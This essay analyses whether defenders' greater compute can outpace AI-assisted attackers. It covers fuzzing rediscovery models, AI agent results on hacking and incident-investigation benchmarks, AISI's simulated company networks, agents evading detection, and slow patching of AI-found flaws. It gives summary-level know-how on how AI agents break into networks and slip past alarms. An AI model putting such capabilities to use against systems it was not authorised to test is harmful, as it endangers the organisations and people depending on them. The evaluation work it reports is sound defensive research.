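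Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they calculated how the recorded runs would have gone at higher speeds, assuming that the machines would lose no time coordinating. Bugs that took one machine five hours and 40 minutes to find would take 512 machines less than a minute. But each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor, such as two. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

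This is because a few bugs are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely rare. A random search finds the easy ones almost at once, but it has to become much larger to have a reasonable chance of finding each of the others.

A defender with 100 times the attacker's compute can find the same flaws much sooner. If the attacker needs 30 days to find certain flaws, the defender can find them in about seven hours. The increase in the number of flaws found is much smaller. If each doubling of compute yields one more flaw, the defender finds only six or seven more than the attacker. But the attacker also needs more and more compute for each new flaw, and has to search software from which the defender has already removed the easy ones.

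It is possible to work out how many flaws the attacker can still expect to find. Let *S*(*x*) be the average number that *x* units of random search turn up. If both sides search independently with the same tool, the attacker finds on average *S*(*D* + *A*) − *S*(*D*) flaws that the defender has missed, exactly as if the attacker had continued the defender's search. If each doubling yields *b* flaws, this comes to

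*b* × log₂(1 + *A*/*D*).

When both sides have the same compute, the attacker can expect to find *b* flaws that the defender missed. When the defender has 100 times as much compute as the attacker, that number falls to 0.014 × *b*. If *b* is 1, about one attacker in 70 finds such a flaw.

An example from Böhme and Falk only partly fits this formula. They imagine that Google has stopped finding critical bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million, and finds five more. They say an attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most five others, which agrees with the formula. But they put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds any at about 15% or less, which seems too low. If a hundredfold increase yields five bugs, each doubling yields about 0.75, and under the formula that attacker would find 1.2 bugs on average.

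### When both sides find the same flaw

The defenders' advantage in these calculations comes from rediscovery, when both sides find the same flaw. An attacker's zero-day loses its value when a defender also finds it and gets it repaired. If this rarely happens, defenders can repair many flaws without fixing the ones attackers hold. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that rediscovery is rare, and that more investment by both sides would therefore strongly favor attackers. A 2017 RAND study of zero-days supports his claim about rediscovery but doesn't settle it.

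Rescorla's argument fits the top of the earlier table, where each side has found only a small share of the flaws and the overlap is tiny. A defender's hundredfold lead in compute changes this most for flaws that are easier to find. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw, a defender who searches in the same way with 100 times the compute is practically certain to find it. If the attacker's chance is 1%, the defender misses the flaw 37% of the time, and if it is 0.1%, the defender misses it 90% of the time. The flaws left for the attacker are therefore each very hard to find.

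Even when the defender has 100 times the attacker's compute, the number of flaws in a program remains crucial because the attacker's small chances of finding each one add up. If a program has 10,000 flaws and the attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding each, the attacker will find ten on average, and the defender will have missed nine of them. Böhme and Falk's results are more encouraging than this example because a random search through the programs they tested yields fewer new bugs as it grows.

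AI may make rediscovery more common. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts, who each search differently. In their model, this overlap helps the defender. It should help most when the attacker uses an open-weight model, because defenders can run the same model on the same software and see what it finds. They can't do this with a model or method the attacker has kept secret.

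Rediscovery helps defenders much less when they have to spread their search over many programs. The table applies the formula to a case where defenders divide their compute equally among 1,000 programs, the attacker searches only one of them, and *b* is 1.

| Defenders' compute for each unit of the attacker's | New flaws the attacker expects if all the programs are different | New flaws if they are all copies of one program |
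|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.014 |
| 250 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.0001 |
| 25,000 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |

Equal scrutiny, shown in the row for 1,000, is not enough, because the attacker can still expect to find a flaw that the defenders have missed. To reduce this to a tenth of a flaw, defenders need a *k* of about 14 for a single shared program and about 14,000 for 1,000 different ones. Against the $10 million group, protecting the shared program would take less than 0.1% of American compute, but protecting the 1,000 different ones would take more than half. Against a rival state, using the whole margin of 7 on a single program would still leave the attacker with an expected 0.2 flaws.

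These totals count all the defenders' compute as one search. Böhme and Falk found that 32 advanced fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries did little better than 32 crude ones. Companies that examine the same software without sharing results may likewise get much less from their combined compute than the table suggests.

The table also assumes that both sides search in the same way. Security specialists who commented on Böhme and Falk's results pointed out that a better fuzzer can cut the compute needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. An attacker with a new method could therefore find flaws that defenders would miss even with 100 times as many machines running the old one. Defenders can reduce this risk by using part of their compute for different models and methods, even if each finds fewer flaws than their best tool. Unlike random fuzzers, AI agents also read code and guess where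 it might fail, so only tests on the agents themselves can show whether the compute they need rises as steeply.

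## What do tests show about spending compute on attack and on defense?

AI agents break into more systems when their operators let them use more compute. Defenders can get much the same benefit by running such agents against their own software and fixing the flaws they find. Researchers haven't shown that extra compute helps as much with investigating an intrusion, though the main test of this was weak.

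### The same agent on attack and on defense

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave the same kind of AI agent both hacking problems and defensive problems, and limited how much it could spend on each. The hacking problems came from Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from professional competitions. In each, the agent had to break into or decode something to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The defensive problems came from Boss of the SOC (security operations center), a public competition from the software company Splunk. The agent had to search recorded network activity to answer 31 questions about two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. It tried every problem three times.

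A higher spending limit clearly helped DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, on attack. It solved 76.1% of the hacking challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On defense, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

Kassianik and colleagues think extra spending has different effects on attack and defense. In a hacking challenge, it lets the agent run more experiments and recover from false starts. In an investigation, it often leads to more searches after the agent has already overlooked the crucial clue. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest defensive score, 93.9%, with about 600 searches and other tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash made almost 5,000 tool calls with the higher limit and scored 20 points lower.

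Other models don't show such a sharp contrast. The table gives scores at $0.80 and at the full $2.10. The researchers got the $0.80 scores by replaying the full runs and counting any attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defense, $0.80 | Defense, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
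| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained more from extra compute on defense than on attack, where it had little room to improve. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defense. DeepSeek v4 Flash was the only model that had plenty of room to improve on defense and still gained nothing there.

### A budget the agent didn't spend

DeepSeek v4 Flash didn't spend more when its limit per attempt doubled from $2.10 to $4.20. Its 93 defensive attempts cost $43.50 with the lower limit and $39.29 with the higher one, averaging 47 and 42 cents each. In the run with the lower limit, it scored no points on attempts that cost more than 80 cents. The agents had no information about their budgets, so they couldn't plan to use them up. A separate limit of 250 messages also cut off 14 attempts in the run with the higher spending limit and 8 in the other.

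The test therefore shows that one agent will stop early even if it is free to continue. It provides little evidence about what defenders could do with 100 times as much compute, because they could use it in ways Kassianik and colleagues didn't try, such as having 100 agents investigate the same incident separately and comparing their answers.

The gain of 0.9 points is also too small to interpret, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. When the researchers repeated the defensive test in late July with OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the scores fell by 12 to 14 points. OpenAI had verified the researchers' account in the meantime, but the researchers can't tell whether that explains the change.

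Some models may have memorized the answers, because the competition has been public since 2017. Without access to the records, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Recalling a memorized answer takes almost no compute, so a model that has memorized half of the answers has less to gain from more compute. A company investigating a new intrusion can't rely on memorized answers.

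The attack scores have a different problem because the researchers counted refusals as failures. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused, but Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% at first and 87.2% after OpenAI verified the account. Fable's and Sol's scores reflect how the companies restrict their models, so a low score doesn't mean that the model can't hack.

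Investigating recorded incidents is also only one part of defense. The agent knew that an intrusion had happened and what to look for, and for 23 of the 31 questions it received the answers to earlier ones. A real security team has to notice that something is wrong before it can investigate, and it also has to stop the intrusion.

The choice of model mattered far more than the budget. Defensive scores ranged from 38.4% for GLM 4.7 Flash, a small model, to 93.9% for Opus 4.8. This suggests that investigators may gain more from the performance effect, in which large spenders get better models, than from longer runs. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone could download, scored 87.1%, only 6.8 points below the best model.

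### What more tokens buy an attacker

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* covers a much wider range of budgets. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran the study with Irregular, a company that tests how well AI can hack. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps.

In AISI's tests, doubling the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points each time. AI agents therefore need exponentially more compute for steady gains, as the random fuzzers did in Böhme and Falk's tests.

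This limits how much a large lead in compute can help on a single task. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, a defender using 250 times as many tokens as an attacker on the same problem would have a success rate 43 points higher. The extra points could still matter a lot, because they come from the harder problems. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

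At 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI also looked at the cost per success, including the money spent on failed attempts. As the budget per attempt grew, this cost first fell, because short attempts rarely succeeded, and then rose, because long attempts continued after the agent had made a fatal mistake or chosen a hopeless approach. Anyone with a lot of compute may therefore do better to start new attempts than to let one agent run for weeks.

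Longer tasks need disproportionately more tokens. A later AISI study compared the time a human expert needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A task that takes the expert one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Going by these round numbers, a task twice as long takes three to four times as many tokens.

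Not all of this is a return on compute. The essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates getting better results on the same task from using more tokens because the task is bigger. Similarly, a person needs more hours for a longer job without becoming any better at it. AISI explains the smooth rise in success rates partly this way, since each larger budget brings another group of tasks within reach.

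### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and it was still making progress near that limit. According to The Decoder, no model in the later study finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

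A newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the success rate, to 6 of 10 attempts, with the same limit, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI deliberately put weaknesses in both ranges, but none in its hardest range, "Zero Energy". That range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and has encrypted internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and software that looks for malicious programs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), agents began on a machine that could reach the network but had no login, and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password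 for the research department.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could complete. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

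A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. At the lower price, a criminal group with $10 million could pay for almost 60,000 runs. It couldn't simply buy them from OpenAI, because AISI tested the models without the safeguards that the public versions have. But the NCSC expects open-weight models with similar skills during 2027, and those may be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. (DeepSeek's model did much worse on the longer attack in "The Last Ones".)

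A real company would be harder to attack than the simulated network in some ways and easier in others. An error in a router's settings let the agents reach internal servers from their starting machine. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

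### With nobody watching the network

"Zero Energy" resembles Lohn's case of an attacker who breaks one layer at a time, except that no person or AI was responding to alarms or failed attempts. Without a response, more layers make the attack longer and more expensive but don't stop a patient attacker.

A faster attack is more likely to finish before defenders notice it. Suppose defenders notice an intruder at a random time, after 24 hours on average. According to Lohn's formula for detection, an attack of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's typical time, then has a 17% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance is 53% for the newer model's 15.4 hours and 80% for its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. To bring the 53% back down to 17%, defenders would have to notice intruders within about nine hours on average.

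These ranges don't show whether compute can provide that speed. An AI monitor could examine far more activity than human staff can, but AISI hasn't yet published results from a range where such a monitor tries to stop the attack. AISI says it plans to add active defenses.

There is a little evidence about how well agents hide. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of the tests of evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was much better at finding flaws and carrying out long attacks. But even an agent that is bad at hiding can go unnoticed if the alarms aren't set up to detect what it does. When AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alarm system didn't flag anything they did.

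The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said attacks like the one on "Zero Energy" would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

### Attacking one's own software

Defenders can use these offensive skills too, because they need to find the same flaws as attackers. Irregular tested these skills on 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and devices. None of the flaws had been planted, and some challenges required the model to discover a previously unknown one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

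Astra found a flaw in a widely used database that would let an attacker on the same network take over the database process and run commands on the server. It found another in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code, though Irregular had switched off another layer of protection that an attacker would normally have to get through. A third flaw let a phone app change text messages that it only had permission to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organizations responsible. Each could have become a zero-day if an attacker had run the same search first.

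Irregular compared different models, so its results don't measure what a larger budget would have achieved. But they do show that a better model can achieve the same result with less compute. At the same price per token, successful runs with Astra would have cost substantially less than Sol's because they used fewer tokens.

The defenders' margin depends heavily on how much extra inference compute it takes to make up for a weaker model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to do equally well. If defenders had 250 times an attacker's inference compute and a model trained with ten times as much compute, their lead would be equivalent to having about 6,000 times the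 attacker's inference compute with equal models. Long, difficult tasks favor the larger model even more. But the advantage from a better model disappears if the attacker has stolen the defenders' model, and it is small if open-weight models are only a few months behind.

Defenders may also get more out of the same model because they have better access to their own systems. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A company has the source code of its own programs, while an attacker often has only the finished product. (For open-source software, which anyone can read, this advantage doesn't exist.)

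Every model AISI tried in its own cloud found something worth fixing, and different models had different strengths. This supports spreading part of a large budget across several models. AISI expects models to find more with larger budgets, based on its attack tests, but it hasn't measured this in the defensive exercise.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it, and the tests by AISI and Irregular measure successful attacks, not repairs. Kassianik and colleagues mention a benchmark, BountyBench, that does include repairs. It tests whether agents can detect, exploit and fix flaws in real programs for which companies have paid rewards.

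### Work that an agent can check for itself

In the AISI study of token budgets, extra compute helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, and helped little where feedback was missing or late. The Decoder reports that success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens, while on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

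This finding is a reason to expect some defensive tasks to benefit more from extra compute than others. An agent looking for a flaw can feed the program a suspicious input and see whether the program crashes. An agent testing a company's network can check whether it has obtained the administrator's password. Both agents can discard thousands of wrong ideas without asking a person to check them, so more compute lets them try more ideas.

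Repair should fall somewhere in between. An agent can rerun the original attack to check that it no longer works, and it can run the program's existing tests. But the repair may leave another way to attack the program or break something the tests don't cover, and neither check would reveal that. More compute would help the agent search for such problems, but it still wouldn't know whether it had found them all.

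An investigator has much less information. If someone logs in to an employee's account from a foreign country at night, the records may not show whether it was a thief or the employee on holiday. More reasoning about the same records won't settle that, but calling the employee might. Security teams face the same difficulty when deciding whether an alarm is false, which is a large part of their daily work.

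The lack of feedback matters more because defenders have to keep up with every event, not just a few. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that this will get harder as AI makes attacks cheaper and more numerous. It offers no measurements, but the prices from the tests allow a rough estimate of what defenders would spend. Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents for each attempt at an investigation question. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a day, each alert takes as much work as one question, and an attacker spends $168 on one serious attack a month. The company then spends about $9,300 a month on alerts, 55 times what the attacker spends. If there are 1,000 such companies and only one of them is attacked each month, together they spend 55,000 times as much as the attacker, which is more than twice the entire American margin over the $10 million group.

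Companies could reduce this cost by letting a cheaper model screen the alerts first. They would have to check that it is also cheaper for this work, because DeepSeek v4 Flash cost about 50% more per attempt than Opus 4.8 as a result of making many more searches. It also got more answers wrong.

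## Do flaws that defenders find first get fixed in time?

Many flaws that defenders find first don't get fixed in time. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let selected defenders use strong hacking models before the public could, and these defenders found flaws much faster than programmers could fix them. Maintainers, the programmers responsible for open-source software, have fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Even then, a fix protects an organization only after the organization installs it, which can take from a day to many months.

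### From discovery to installation

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers, gives an idea of how long each step takes. In mid-October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents needed 12 hours to find 2,308 possible bugs in the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach. Other agents then confirmed 1,724 of the bugs in 30 hours by triggering them on isolated virtual machines. The agents eventually turned 948 separate flaws into working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a computer, and wrote a patch to fix each one. The whole run cost $1.2 million.

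The work then had to wait for people, because OpenAI's security researchers review every attack, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers. They have good reason to check. In an early run, 20 of 200 supposedly successful attacks had used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to exploit. When the scan and the manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had been fixed in the official code and fixes for another 43 were waiting to be added. At that rate, fixing all of them would take about five months. Other researchers were reporting kernel flaws at the same time, so some of the 61 fixes may not be due to OpenAI. But the pace may be improving. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing on November 8 that fixes were now coming in faster than new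 reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

A fix to the official Linux code protects a computer only once it is installed there. The company that packages Linux for its customers first has to include the fix in an update. Each customer then has to test the update with its own programs and find a time to restart its machines. A bank may allow restarts only on certain nights, a hospital may need a scanner's manufacturer to approve the update first, and some old equipment gets no updates at all.

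More compute helps defenders find and confirm flaws, draft patches and do much of the testing faster. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from the security company Trail of Bits describe using an AI model to build a complete fuzzing setup in less than a day. They estimate that this would have taken at least several weeks by hand. But however much compute defenders have, a maintainer still has to decide whether a patch suits the rest of the program, and the bank still has to wait for its maintenance night to install it.

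Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Red Hat's Linux business, estimates that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). He also cites a figure that attackers start using a flaw seven days before defenders know it exists. If both figures are right, a large company would be open to attack for almost seven weeks. The seven-day figure presumably covers only flaws that attackers use, which are a minority of all flaws. Red Hat sells help with patching, so it benefits if the problem looks urgent.

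### Who got the strong models first

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The project let chosen organizations search their own software for flaws with Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company. Anthropic invited only around 40 organizations at first, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike and Google, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). In June it announced about 150 more, including security firms, open-source providers and the US government, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*.

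By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies searching their own code can often fix flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

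Open-source software is slower to repair because an outsider often finds the flaw and a volunteer has to fix it. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that advises companies on security. By November 2, the totals had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 patched, according to Anthropic (2026). The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

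Most of the possible flaws that the models find haven't reached a maintainer. The models had produced 37,966 by November, and the outside security firms that Anthropic pays to check them had reviewed 6,376. If the firms did all that work in the seven months after April, they would need nearly three more years to review the rest at that speed. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. It now sends many findings to maintainers without an outside check, partly because some maintainers have asked for every finding, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out this way.

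Outsiders doubt some of these figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public record of individual findings, far fewer than 629. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic withholds them because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, which is sensible but means nobody else can check the totals.

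The flaws waiting to be fixed are also less dangerous on average than the AI's ratings suggest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but minor. The security firms had judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they count duplicates and bugs that a maintainer may see no need to fix as real. Maintainers can safely ignore many reports, but they have to spend time on each one to find out which.

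### Reports that come with help

OpenAI launched its program, Daybreak, in May 2026. It gives defenders models with fewer restrictions on hacking once OpenAI has verified who they are. Cisco, Cloudflare, Oracle and several large security companies were among the first users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that "thousands" of professionals had joined by November. Max Justicz, a hobbyist he interviewed, got in by uploading a photo of his driver's license. A model then took two hours to find a severe flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Justicz said OpenAI later seemed to have made the model he could use worse at finding flaws. Such limits keep attackers out, but attackers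 can also use open-weight models whose safeguards someone has removed.

OpenAI pays for engineering help as well as compute for open-source projects. In Patch the Planet, part of Daybreak, a Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on a project, checks every finding and writes patches. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Its engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and the projects had accepted 472, or 23% of all the issues and 70% of those with a patch. Maintainers therefore seem willing to accept good repairs once someone has written them. The 23% is higher than Glasswing's 12%, but these projects had agreed to take part, and their issues may have been easier to fix.

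Maintainers disagree about whether all this is a burden. Some told Anthropic they had no capacity left and asked it to slow down. In March, the company HackerOne had already paused a program that paid people for finding flaws in open-source software, because maintainers couldn't repair them fast enough. But a security engineer writing in The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) had only one bad experience with a maintainer, and most offered to check the AI's findings themselves. One participant in Patch the Planet said that it had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days and that its reports were better than any others the project had received all year. (Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.)

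A repair that arrives in time can ruin an attacker's work. OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox shortly before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers win money for breaking into popular software. Mozilla patched it two days before the contest, and five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox withdrew, apparently because they had been relying on the same flaw. The earlier models of the search for flaws depend on this kind of rediscovery, where defenders find the same flaws as attackers. Here the fix came in time because Mozilla could change its own browser within days.

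### Attackers read the repairs too

A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a program copies a file into memory without checking that it fits, and the repair adds the missing check. Anyone can find the added check by comparing the old and new code, then make a file that is too big. Every computer still running the old version will accept that file. The security researcher Himanshu Anand claims that AI can go from a repair to a working attack in 30 minutes, according to The Hacker News, though this is not a measured average. OpenAI also expects models weaker than the best ones to be able to write attacks once a flaw is public.

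The software industry's usual rules give limited protection against this. A researcher who finds a flaw normally keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. The 45 days give users time to install the patch before the details are published. But when open-source software is patched, the changed code is public immediately, and AI can work out much of the flaw from it. The 90 days also end a month before a four-month lead does, even if no one has written a patch.

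Defenders also can't rely on a flaw staying secret until it is patched. Anand mentions ten unrelated researchers who found the same bug within six weeks. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 21, 2026 describes critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Researchers using an OpenAI model found one, and the security company Wiz independently discovered and reported them. OpenAI spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers and with companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared protections before the announcement. These companies can filter out dangerous requests before they reach a website, which partly protects the site until it is patched.

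### Six weeks in one organization, nine months in another

Suppose defenders discover a flaw today with the best available model. Attackers will have an equally good model in four months, which is how far open models lagged behind in May. One organization installs the repair in six weeks and another takes nine months. If attackers need their own model to find the flaw, the first organization is protected about eleven weeks before they can find it, while the second is vulnerable for five months.

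But the developer has to publish the repair before either organization can install it. Let *L* be the defenders' lead, *r* the time until the developer publishes the repair and *i* the time until an organization has installed it, all counted from the discovery. If attackers can work from the repair, the organization is vulnerable for

*i* − min(*L*, *r*).

The table assumes that the developer publishes after two weeks. Its first row adds an organization whose computers install updates automatically within a day.

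| Repair installed after | Vulnerable if attackers need their own model | Vulnerable if attackers work from the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks and a day | Never | One day |
| Six weeks | Never | Four weeks |
| Nine months | Five months | Eight and a half months |

Publishing a repair later wouldn't shorten the times in the last column. If the developer publishes it within the four months, an organization is vulnerable for as long as it takes to install the repair. Defenders can use the lead to write and test the repair and to prepare filters like Cloudflare's, but organizations install it only after attackers know where to look for the flaw.

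Extra compute changes little here. If OpenAI had used twice as many agents on Linux, it might have saved six hours of searching. If the leading developers doubled their training compute relative to the best open developer's, their lead would grow by four to five months under the earlier formula, assuming the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year. That would be almost enough for the slow organization if attackers needed their own model, but it wouldn't help against attackers who work from the repair.

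The example assumes the worst case, in which someone attacks as soon as an attack is possible. Garrity noted in November that attackers were using almost none of the flaws Glasswing had made public. But Google's threat researchers found that the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled during 2026, and that the number attackers exploited followed a similar trend, according to ITPro.

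### Organizations that nobody defends

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organizations like the slow one "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

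Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble, because weak companies far outnumber skilled hackers and most escape attack. Companies also don't pay for all the damage from an attack, since their customers suffer if personal data leaks. The paper argues that AI will make the gamble much worse by reducing the need for skilled hackers. If a criminal expects to gain $2,000 on average from attacking a small firm, it isn't worth paying $5,000 for an expert's time, but it may well be worth paying $168, the price of a typical run by the model that beat AISI's hardest simulated network.

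A large national total of defensive compute does almost nothing by itself to protect such a firm. Glasswing's partners can repair the operating system it uses, but the firm still has to install the repair, and nobody outside is looking at the firm's own programs and settings. *s* × *M* must exceed *k* for each target separately. If nobody uses any compute to defend this firm, its *s* is zero and its defense fails however large *M* is. An outsider who wanted to help would need permission to examine the network and someone at the firm to act on the results.

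Maschmeyer (2026) is more hopeful about defense as a whole. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, he argues that attackers rely on deceiving people and systems, while defenders rely on detecting attackers, and that AI is much better at detection than at deception. AI also works better with more data. The organizations with the most to lose tend to be large and have big networks, so they have more data to analyze and gain the most from automation. An attacker who wants to break into one important target needs a model that doesn't make things up or repeat familiar tricks.

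His main examples fit this view. In 2025, hackers working for the Chinese government had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, and most of the attacks failed. In 2026, a small group used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but a month earlier another group had stolen more than 15 times as much without AI. Later results weaken the claim about familiar tricks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents used ten techniques new to outside experts in a sample of 166 of the attacks on Linux.

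Even if Maschmeyer is right about detection, size doesn't guarantee fast repairs. Hellekson estimates that Fortune 500 companies, which have huge amounts of data, still take over 40 days to fix flaws. Maschmeyer accepts that attackers may win if bureaucracy keeps patching slow. He also expects small organizations to suffer most from attacks that use AI, because they can't afford advanced defenses. His argument is therefore mostly compatible with the one about trailing-edge organizations, since AI could make a ministry or a big bank safer while making a small clinic less safe.

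### Getting protection to the slow organizations

Automatic updates are probably the easiest way to get fixes installed sooner. They work well for browsers and phones, where a restart disrupts little, and they reach people who have never heard of the flaw. They work less well for a water utility, whose engineers will want to test an update before installing it on the systems that control the pumps. Developers can reduce the testing needed by releasing security fixes separately from new features.

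With shared hosting, a small organization runs its software on a large provider's machines, and the provider's staff install the patches. Defenders also have fewer different systems to examine, so they need much less compute. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that companies on Google's infrastructure often still run a lot of homegrown software. And if everyone uses the same provider, one successful attack on it could reach all of them.

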